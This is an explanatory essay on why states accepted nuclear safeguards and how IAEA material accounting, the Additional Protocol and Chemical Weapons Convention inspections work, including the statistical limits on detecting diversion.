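Agreement on inspection took longer. The American draft of 1965 required "IAEA or equivalent" safeguards, and the Soviet draft did not mention inspection. By the end of 1967 the Soviet Union had reversed its position. It demanded IAEA inspection for every state that gave up nuclear weapons and would accept no equivalent. This meant letting inspectors into its allies' plants, though not into the Soviet Union.

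This was a problem for Euratom, whose members had inspected themselves for almost ten years and were happy with the arrangement. Some Western observers thought the Soviet Union was being strict mainly to embarrass West Germany, which could not object without seeming to want a bomb. Quester finds some truth in this but thinks the Soviet position was also reasonable. If Euratom had been able to opt out, Japan would have asked for the same exemption, and the Americans would not have liked a Warsaw Pact agency that inspected only its own members. The superpowers published a joint draft in August 1967 with the article on inspection left blank, and filled it in the following January. Every non-nuclear member would have to reach an agreement with the IAEA, but could do so "either individually or together with other states", which allowed Euratom's members to negotiate as a group.

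West Germany and Japan also had a commercial objection, because both were building nuclear industries that would compete with American and British firms. They feared that inspectors might pass their companies' methods to competitors, who would have no inspectors in their own plants. In December 1967 the United States and Britain therefore offered to open their civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA. This could not limit bomb-making, since both countries could make all the bombs they wanted in military plants. Quester calls the offer a publicity gesture, but thinks it may have helped in countries that wanted the great powers to share the burden. The Soviet Union did not make a similar offer until the 1980s.

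Negotiators dealt with industrial espionage more directly in the model safeguards agreement of 1971, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A committee of member states had begun work on it in 1970. Several of its rules met the complaints of the countries with the most industry to inspect:

- On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points", the places in a plant where measurements and cameras give enough information to follow the nuclear material. They had no general right to wander through the building.
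- The Agency had to protect commercial secrets, and to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development.
- A state could turn down individual inspectors.
- The Agency had to make use of the state's own accounting system and not duplicate it.

These rules made cheating harder to detect. An inspector who follows declared material between agreed points is unlikely to find a secret plant elsewhere, and Baker notes that the system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. But without the rules, the most advanced countries without nuclear weapons might have stayed out of the treaty. In 1973 Euratom and the IAEA agreed that Euratom would keep its inspectors and the IAEA would verify their findings. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, and Japan, which negotiated terms comparable to Euratom's, ratified it in 1976.

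### What buyers got in return

The simplest explanation is that states wanted access to nuclear technology. Only a few countries could supply reactors and enriched fuel, and once the main suppliers insisted on inspection, a government that wanted nuclear power had to admit inspectors or build everything itself. Quester calls inspection "the price of nuclear electricity". Even Cuba, whose leader Fidel Castro had rejected outside inspection after the missile crisis of 1962, would have to accept IAEA inspectors if it wanted a Soviet reactor. A government with no plans for a bomb gave up very little by agreeing to inspection.

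This accounts well for the early inspections of single reactors, but it explains less well why countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The treaty let members sell to countries outside it as long as inspectors could check the items sold, so a country could stay out, buy a reactor and keep its other plants closed to inspectors. The main suppliers did not agree to demand inspection of a customer's whole nuclear industry until 1992, when most countries had already joined the treaty. West Germany was exporting reactors by the late 1960s and needed much less help than most countries.

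### Watching the neighbours

Governments may also have wanted inspection to assure them that their neighbours weren't building nuclear weapons. A government might most like to be the only one with the bomb, but still prefer a world where nobody has it to one where everybody does. The worst outcome for it is to hold back while a rival builds the bomb in secret. If inspectors can rule that out with reasonable confidence, holding back becomes the sensible choice for both countries. More than 30 countries have looked into making nuclear weapons at some point, and only nine have them today.

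*Into the bargain*, a history thesis on the treaty's negotiation, gives some support to the idea that non-nuclear states wanted these rules. It argues that superpower cooperation was necessary but not enough, and that states without nuclear weapons wrote some of their own preferences into the treaty, helped by parallel talks on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America.

But many states joined without this assurance from the rival they feared most. Egypt ratified in 1981 although Israel was still outside the treaty. American protection let Japan and West Germany accept inspectors even though they faced China and the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons and were allowed to keep them.

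### Pressure from the superpowers

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two common views of the Nonproliferation Treaty, as a fair bargain and as a cartel of nuclear powers. In its model, most states comply voluntarily because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, but some want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them. This is feasible only if there are few such states. The superpowers also have to cooperate, because if only one of them puts pressure on a country, it bears the whole burden, and the other can win that country's friendship by standing aside.

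Soviet behaviour in 1968 fits this quite well. The Soviet Union pressed almost all the Arab states to sign, which was unpopular in their capitals, when it could have let the Americans take the blame for an unpopular treaty. Romania had criticised the draft extensively only a few months earlier, but it signed on the first day. Quester infers that Moscow had warned its ally to show its independence on some less sensitive issue. But Moscow would sacrifice only so much for the treaty. After it invaded Czechoslovakia that August, Italy, Switzerland and several other countries that might have been about to sign decided to wait.

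Historians disagree about why the superpowers began to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman say the United States had learned from France, and the Soviet Union from China, how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks this neglects the wider Cold War. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, the United States had much more reason to keep tight control of nuclear weapons in Europe, and he believes the Soviet Union had always worried more about Germany than about China. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) is closer to Coe and Vaynman, and describes arms control as partly a way for the superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. In all three accounts, though, the two governments had decided by the mid-1960s that they wanted fewer nuclear states.

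Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's history between 1954 and 1969 that a security guarantee may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw it. Allies could also use the threat of going nuclear to bargain. Volpe (2018) cites a 1975 American intelligence assessment that a handful of them had demanded concessions this way. West Germany, Italy, South Korea and Australia wanted more military help and firmer defence commitments, while Japan wanted Okinawa back.

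The case for sanctions is harder to see in the record. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law. But he argues that they have deterred other states from starting. Governments that fear sanctions never begin, so sanctions fall on the states that care least about them, and their failure there makes the whole policy look useless. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. States that depended more on the United States were also less likely to start one.

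That correlation is hard to interpret, because a state that depends on the United States has a lot to lose from American sanctions but may also have less need for a bomb because the United States protects it. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, Coe objects that Miller's later book neglects the Soviet Union's part. The timing also limits what sanctions can explain, since West Germany and Japan had both ratified the treaty by 1976, before the threat of sanctions became fully credible. Sanctions may have kept countries from changing their minds, but they probably weren't why most members joined.

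### Little military information at risk

For most states the transparency–security trade-off was mild, because inspectors at isolated civilian plants see few military secrets.

The exceptions are good evidence for this view, because in each case governments kept inspectors away from places where they might have learned real military secrets. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in Poland and Romania while still treating inspection at home as espionage. The Netherlands and Italy both had plans for nuclear-powered warships in the 1960s. An inspector aboard a submarine would learn about much more than its fuel, so the 1971 model agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection while using it for a military purpose other than weapons.

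The West German and Japanese complaints also fit this explanation, since they were mainly about commercial secrets, which narrower access could protect. The light burden of inspection explains why a government that had already decided against the bomb would not fight very hard over inspectors, but it isn't a reason to accept them, and it doesn't explain why the government decided against the bomb.

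### Three holdouts and a late joiner

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Yet each accepted IAEA inspectors at some facilities it had bought from other countries, such as India's American-built power station at Tarapur. They were willing to host inspectors in return for technology, but they refused inspection of all their nuclear facilities, which would have meant giving up the bomb.

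India's neighbour China was one of the five states the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons, so joining would have left India permanently at a disadvantage. Superpower pressure was also weak. Quester, writing two years before India's first nuclear test, thought both superpowers were slowly becoming resigned to India going nuclear, because neither trusted the other to stay tough with such a large and important country. India made the plutonium for the test in a reactor that Canada had supplied without IAEA inspection. Foreign suppliers then cut back their sales for decades, which hurt India badly but did not change its mind. In 2008 they agreed to resume full civilian trade, and India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection while keeping its weapons plants closed to inspectors. That arrangement fits the technology and low-cost explanations very well, but only because it did not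 require India to disarm.

Pakistan said for years that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty if India did, as one would expect if neighbours matter most. Pakistan's case also shows how quickly enforcement can weaken. The United States cut off aid over Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1979, then needed its help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said that although the United States still objected to the programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Maddux and Macdonald describe research showing that after American officials failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from developing nuclear weapons, they pressed all three to keep the weapons hidden and not to test them. Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further, perhaps by tying sales of F-4 fighter aircraft to Israel signing the treaty, if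 these countries had mattered less to its strategy.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk did not admit that the weapons had existed until March 1993, after inspectors had begun checking the country's nuclear material. The country's security had improved by the time it joined, since Cuba had agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops from nearby Angola and the Soviet Union was no longer backing South Africa's enemies. De Klerk also wanted the country to escape its isolation as apartheid ended. Some observers suspect that the outgoing white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors.

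South Africa had asked other states in the region to join too, and several did. But none of them could have built a bomb, so fear of a neighbour's programme explains little here. Sanctions failed to stop South Africa's programme while it was running, as Miller would predict, though the hope of escaping them probably helped to end it. South Africa also got rid of its bombs before it invited inspectors, so by then it had very little left to protect.

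In all four countries, the decision about the bomb came first and largely settled the decision about inspectors. The same seems to be true of most members. Security and superpower pressure better explain why the difficult cases gave up the bomb, while technology, the small military sacrifice involved and the concessions of 1968–1971 better explain why countries that had given it up were willing to be inspected. Argentina and Brazil, which refused full inspection until the 1990s, also accepted it only after their rivalry had eased.

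For many members, none of this mattered much. They had no reactors and no prospect of a bomb, so they gave up almost nothing by joining. The count of 191 parties therefore makes the treaty look more persuasive than it was.

### The promise to disarm

Non-nuclear states have complained since the 1960s that the treaty is unequal. Yugoslavia expressed serious reservations about this even as it ratified. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states lost the leverage of a future vote on renewal. The United States and Russia have since dismantled thousands of warheads, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. Since New START expired, the two largest arsenals have had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*.

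Brazil has long refused to sign the Additional Protocol, arguing that countries without nuclear weapons should not take on new duties while the nuclear-armed states neglect theirs. It already accepts the basic inspections but objects to giving more access without getting anything further in return.

The members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, and failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of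 Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward for adoption.

The draft had already lost most of its commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened, including passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that they also removed mild requests for more transparency about their own weapons, and predicts that many other countries will conclude that the five care about the treaty only as a way to stop others from getting nuclear weapons.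 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told reporters that members' legal obligations remain in force, but that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

The conference was also a bad sign for Coe and Vaynman's theory that the treaty survives because great powers act together against the few states that want the bomb. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, had already warned that growing competition between the United States, China and Russia was eroding that cooperation. In New York the five still agreed to protect their own arsenals, but not on how to treat a state that had broken the rules. The final draft dropped a paragraph about North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

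## How do nuclear inspections work, and why did they become more intrusive?

Nuclear inspectors check a state's records of its uranium and plutonium much as auditors check financial accounts. Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency rarely looked for anything a state had not declared. It then learned that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings close to those the Agency's inspectors visited.

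### Following plutonium through a plant

Reprocessing plants are the hardest nuclear facilities to audit. They chop up spent reactor fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium. Inspectors at a power station can count fuel assemblies and read their serial numbers, but at a reprocessing plant the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid and comes out as a powder, so its quantity has to be measured.

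Inspection starts before the plant opens. The government fills in a questionnaire about the building, its equipment and how nuclear material will move through it. Inspectors visit to check that the plant matches its drawings, and they return periodically to check that the layout hasn't changed. The plant also needs accounting zones, called material balance areas, and fixed points for measuring the material that enters, leaves and stays in each one.

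Once the plant is running, the operator records every batch that enters or leaves. About once a year, it stops the plant, flushes out as much material as it can and measures what is left. The Agency then receives an itemised list of the type, form, quantity and location of all the material (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors come at about the same time to compare the list with the material.

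Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take a random sample. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A government that emptied four of them would have 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors would need to measure 87 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty one, or 11 cans for a 20% chance. In the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, 90% is the "high" detection rate and 20% is the "low" one.

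But the government could instead take 40 g from every can, only 2% of the contents, and a quick check would find every can nearly full. Inspectors therefore combine methods. They weigh cans and measure the gamma rays and neutrons coming from them, which quickly exposes an empty can or a dummy. They also send small samples from a few cans to laboratories, where chemists can measure the plutonium much more precisely.

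The last step is to work out how much material is unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

- PB: the stock at the beginning of the period
- X: everything that came in
- Y: everything that went out
- PE: the stock at the end of the period

At a plant that handles only whole fuel assemblies, the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount found should be zero, and any other result needs explaining. At a reprocessing plant the difference is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. Operators recover some of that plutonium only when they dismantle the plant. In some years the plant even seems to have gained plutonium.

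### How much, and how soon

The IAEA's detection targets depend on how much of a material a bomb would need and how quickly a state could turn it into bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the agency's 2022 glossary, and the deadlines come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
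| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium); 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs. Even so, the deadlines are somewhat lenient. A well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, while the deadline is one month. The quantities are also debatable. The Agency's 8 kg figure allows for losses in manufacturing, but the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

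### What the accounts can miss

Suppose the Agency wants to detect a loss of 8 kg using only the accounts. Even if nothing is missing, errors make the MUF figure vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ, so the Agency must decide how large the figure has to be before it raises an alarm. Setting the alarm at 1.645σ limits false alarms to 5%.

If someone has taken an amount L, the figure varies around L instead. For the Agency to catch 95% of such cases, L has to be another 1.645σ above the alarm level. The smallest loss it can reliably detect is therefore 3.29σ. For that to be 8 kg, σ can be no more than about 2.4 kg. If the Agency accepts a 90% chance of detection, which is its own "high" standard, σ can be about 2.7 kg.

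The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in accounting for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, based on operating experience from the 1970s. That is nearly good enough at a small plant. Japan's Tokai plant separated 259 kg in 2004, according to the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, so a 1% error is 2.6 kg. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the error is 80 kg. The table assumes 1% error and 5% false alarms throughout, with the whole loss happening within one accounting period.

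| Plant and accounting period | Plutonium handled | Error (σ) | Chance of noticing an 8 kg loss | Loss needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, one year | 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 93% | 8.5 kg |
| Large plant, one year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| Large plant, one month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 33% | 22 kg |
| Large plant, one week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | over 99% | 5 kg |

With yearly accounts at the large plant, an 8 kg theft would set off the alarm 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. A government would have to take enough material for about 33 bombs before the accounts alone were likely to expose it.

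Engineers have known about this problem for decades. According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, American officials ran into it with the Barnwell plant, built in the 1970s to process five tonnes of fuel a day. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described it in a 1990 paper that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls seminal.

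Gaps of this size occur in practice. In January 2003 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than Japan had originally estimated, out of a total of nearly 7 tonnes. A Japanese official attributed most of the gap to poor measurement and miscalculation. This explanation is very likely right, since an estimate of how much plutonium a reactor has produced can easily be off by 3%, but the accounts could not prove it.

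### Seals, cameras and more frequent accounts

Seals reduce how much material inspectors have to remeasure. After measuring a container, inspectors close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they can rely on the old measurement, and only the material still moving through the plant adds new measurement error.

The Agency uses cameras and radiation detectors to detect the movement of nuclear material rather than missing weight. Anyone removing 8 kg of plutonium has to get it out through a door, a hatch or a pipe, and the Agency can watch those however uncertain the accounts are. The Japanese government made this point when CNIC complained that small yearly discrepancies could add up to a bomb's worth. It is a good reply, but while the Agency can calculate the chance that its accounts will reveal a theft, nobody can calculate the chance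 that a camera will, because that depends on how clever the thief is. The tricks the Agency lists include tampering with the equipment, swapping in dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are visiting.

More frequent accounts also help, as the table shows, because less plutonium passes through the plant in a week than in a year. This has three drawbacks:

- An operator can't stop and flush a large plant every week, so it has to estimate what is still in the pipes, and those estimates are less accurate than ordinary measurements.
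- Frequent tests produce frequent false alarms. With a 5% rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% for monthly accounts and 93% for weekly ones.
- A patient thief can take a little at a time. Stealing 8 kg over a year means taking about 0.7 kg a month, far less than the monthly error of 6.7 kg.

The Agency can look for slow theft by adding the monthly figures together, but the errors add up too. If each month's error is independent, the error for the year is 23 kg, which is still far too large. It rises to 80 kg if the same badly calibrated instrument causes the error every month.

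Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, is the only one of this size in a country without nuclear weapons. At full capacity it would separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The plant's planners began discussing safeguards with the Agency in 1988, when nobody had a model for inspecting such a large plant, and experts from several countries spent the next four years on the problem, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. These limits matter much less for most other countries, because their plutonium stays inside used fuel that inspectors can count.

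### From one plant to a whole country

According to Krawec, the Agency uses three kinds of information to reach its yearly conclusion about a country as a whole: what the government reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. A database gathers public material twice a day, and analysts sort the material on their assigned countries by hand.

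The analysts look for contradictions. For example, the Agency tries to match every shipment of nuclear material that one country reports with a receipt reported by another. If no country reports receiving a shipment, someone has made a mistake or is hiding material.

Much of this is fairly recent. In the 1980s the Agency mainly checked whether declared material was still where it should be. Iraq's declared material passed that check.

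### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the Agency much wider rights in Iraq. Its inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in several ways. One used huge electromagnets, a method the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War because it was inefficient. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

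Iraq had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. Measuring the declared fuel more accurately would not have revealed that work.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also decided to take the highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and quickly build one bomb before inspectors could raise the alarm. This would have tested the ordinary inspection system, but Iraq had barely begun when the bombing started in January 1991. Safeguards may have discouraged Iraq from diverting the fuel earlier, but once it expected a war, it had much less to fear from being caught.

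Under the 1971 model agreement, safeguards applied to all the nuclear material in a country, declared or not, and the Agency could ask for a "special inspection" outside the usual places. Before 1991 it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site, because it had no good way to find such sites and asking for a visit amounted to accusing a member state of cheating.

### The reforms of the 1990s

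Baker notes that governments strengthened the system considerably because of Iraq's programme. In 1992 the Agency's Board confirmed the Agency's right to carry out special inspections. It also asked governments to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously they could wait until six months before nuclear material arrived.

In 1993 the Agency started a review that was supposed to take two years, so it was called Programme 93+2. The staff sorted their proposals into measures the Agency could already take and measures that needed new legal authority.

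The first group included environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up, and a mass spectrometer can measure the mix of uranium isotopes in less than a millionth of a gram. If a plant claims to make only low-enriched reactor fuel, a few particles of highly enriched uranium on a wall can show that the claim is false. Inspectors have to interpret the particles carefully, though, because second-hand equipment can carry them from another country, as happened in Iran.

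The measures that needed new authority went into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must tell the Agency about much more than nuclear material, including its uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, all the buildings on its nuclear sites, and research on enrichment and reprocessing even when no nuclear material is involved. It must also report exports of specialised equipment and of materials such as very pure graphite and heavy water, which are useful in reactors that make plutonium.

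The Protocol also gives inspectors what the Agency calls complementary access. They normally must give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. In Iraq, complementary access would have given inspectors a way into the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

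The Protocol still falls far short of "anytime, anywhere" inspection. It forbids the Agency from checking a state's additional declarations mechanically or systematically, so inspectors usually need a question to resolve before they visit. It also allows managed access, in which the host can cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The Protocol's main political advantage may be that these visits are ordinary. Baker observes that the Agency investigates suspect sites far more often under the Protocol because it faces much less political resistance.

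The Agency also changed how it used its inspectors. Once it had concluded that a state was hiding nothing, it could make fewer routine checks at some declared plants, an approach called integrated safeguards. Later it began to write a separate plan for each state, based on the most plausible ways that state could get material for a bomb. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat these as separate stages in the development of safeguards. Russia and several other governments worried that tailored plans would let the Agency favour some states for political reasons. The Agency now has a fixed list of six factors it may consider, such as a state's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation.

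The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center warns that the Agency should not let integrated safeguards weaken basic accounting. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile probably depends on the country. Iraq used secret plants for most of its programme, and a better chance of finding such plants justifies fewer routine visits to ordinary power stations. Reducing visits would be much riskier at a plant like Rokkasho, where the accounts are weakest.

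### Who accepted the Additional Protocol

By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols, according to the IAEA. Six of the 144, India and the five recognised nuclear powers, accept inspection of only part of their nuclear industries. At the end of 2024, 47 states had full safeguards but no Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

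Some states under safeguards receive little checking. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol" that suspends most of the usual procedures. The IAEA's Board tightened the protocol's standard text in 2005, but some states still have the old version. The IAEA reported that, for this reason, it could draw no conclusion about 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urged the remaining states to update their agreements.

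Most of the fieldwork takes place in countries with substantial nuclear industries. In 2025 inspectors collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua, in addition to taking measurements and checking cameras. The regular budget for this work was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, or a little over €100,000 for each of the more than 1,300 sites the Agency covers, including the cost of the analysts in Vienna.

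Most states probably accepted the Protocol because it placed little burden on them. A country without centrifuge workshops or uranium mines has little extra to report. Countries with large nuclear industries faced a heavier burden but could also benefit more. Japan, for example, brought its Protocol into force in 1999 and qualified for fewer routine inspections five years later. After Iraq, refusing could also make neighbours suspicious. Some suppliers also made the Protocol a condition of trade. Australia, a major uranium exporter, has required it of customers without nuclear weapons since 2005.

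Egypt has refused to accept more intrusive inspections while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's official objection is also about fairness, since the nuclear powers have not disarmed. But Brazil also has secrets to protect. Its navy developed the centrifuges that enrich its uranium, and the country is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to hide them from inspectors, and the Agency eventually agreed to check the uranium going in and out instead.

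The Protocol would require Brazil to disclose more about where it makes its centrifuges. Brazil could use managed access to hide the design, but inspectors would still learn about the workshops and suppliers. It is hard to tell how much this disclosure matters to Brazil compared with its objection in principle, because both are reasons to refuse the Protocol.

Argentina has no comparable submarine programme, and its position has depended heavily on Brazil's. The two countries have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since 1991, and neither has wanted to upset that arrangement by acting alone. They have also faced less outside pressure than they might have. In 2011 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to require the Additional Protocol from buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology, but they accepted a regional inspection system as a temporary substitute. Only Argentina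 and Brazil could use this exception.

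## Why do chemical plants have international inspectors and biological laboratories none?

For most of the twentieth century, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as one problem. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war, and negotiators separated them only around 1970. By December 2025, 193 countries had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. These countries let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into ordinary commercial factories. The Biological Weapons Convention is older and has 189 members, according to Zanders (2025) in *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control*, but it has no inspectors. The OPCW employs about 500 people in The Hague, while the biological treaty has a support office of about four in Geneva.

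### How chemical inspections work

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, but chemical inspectors cannot focus on a few materials, because thousands of chemicals are poisonous and most of them have ordinary uses. The Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as making plastics, and its type and amount fit that use.

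Inspectors can't observe intentions, so negotiators also drew up three lists, called schedules, that sort chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A fourth group covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since many of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones. The inspection figures in the table come from the OPCW's annual report (2025).

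| Group | Example | Inspections in 2024 | Average inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons, or close to it | Sarin, mustard gas | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2: some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3: heavy industrial use | Phosgene, a First World War gas that plastics makers now use | 10 | 10 |
| Other large chemical plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 137 | 8 |

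Each country may keep at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medicine and testing gas masks. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW every year. A site has to report if it handles more than one tonne a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals, and routine inspections start at 10 tonnes. For a Schedule 3 chemical, a site has to report if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and routine inspections start at 200 tonnes. Most small firms and university laboratories fall below these thresholds.

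The OPCW gives a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. Schedule 3 plants and the fourth group get five days' notice and a visit of no more than 24 hours. According to guidance from India's National Authority CWC, the office that handles inspections there, managers have up to three hours at the start of a visit to brief the team on the site, its safety rules and anything confidential. The inspectors can then tour the plant, question staff and check the records to confirm that the plant does what the government declared and is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

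If the inspectors take a sample, they can set their instrument to compare it only with a library of relevant chemicals and to report only the matches. A company can then show that it isn't making nerve agent without revealing what it is making.

Routine inspections are rare in the fourth group, which has the most plants. Roughly 4,000 of them are open to inspection, so at the 2024 rate the average plant would wait about 30 years for a visit. Some of these plants are also the most flexible in the industry, because staff can quickly rearrange the equipment to make a new product. A government that wanted to hide weapons work in a commercial factory might well choose one of them.

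### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections also miss anything a government has not declared, so the Convention provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, including a military base, and the host has no right to refuse. In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013), who was a chief inspector at the OPCW for nearly a decade, calls this the Convention's most significant feature.

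The accusing government has to name the site and explain what it suspects. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it thinks the request is frivolous or abusive. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority, so the accused country can't block an inspection with the support of a few allies. Citizens of either country can't join the inspection team, although the accuser can propose an observer to accompany it.

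The deadlines below come from the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Latest time, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the host which site the inspectors will visit |
| 12 hours after | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The host accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or proposes a wider one |
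| 36 hours after | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they can watch the exits and sample air and soil |
| 108 hours after | The host lets the inspectors inside |

With the minimum notice, a host government can take up to five days to let inspectors in. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours. If the government has already declared the plant, inspectors should get in a little over a day after they arrive.

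Once inspectors are inside, the rules of managed access allow the host to cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, or limit the inspectors to a share of the buildings, which they pick at random. The host can also limit chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

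Five days is long enough to remove documents and small containers, especially since inspectors are not allowed to search people or their private cars as they leave the site. Cleaning a production line well enough to pass chemical analysis is much harder, because traces of nerve agent and its breakdown products persist in seals, paint and soil. The procedure should therefore work better against a factory than against a small laboratory.

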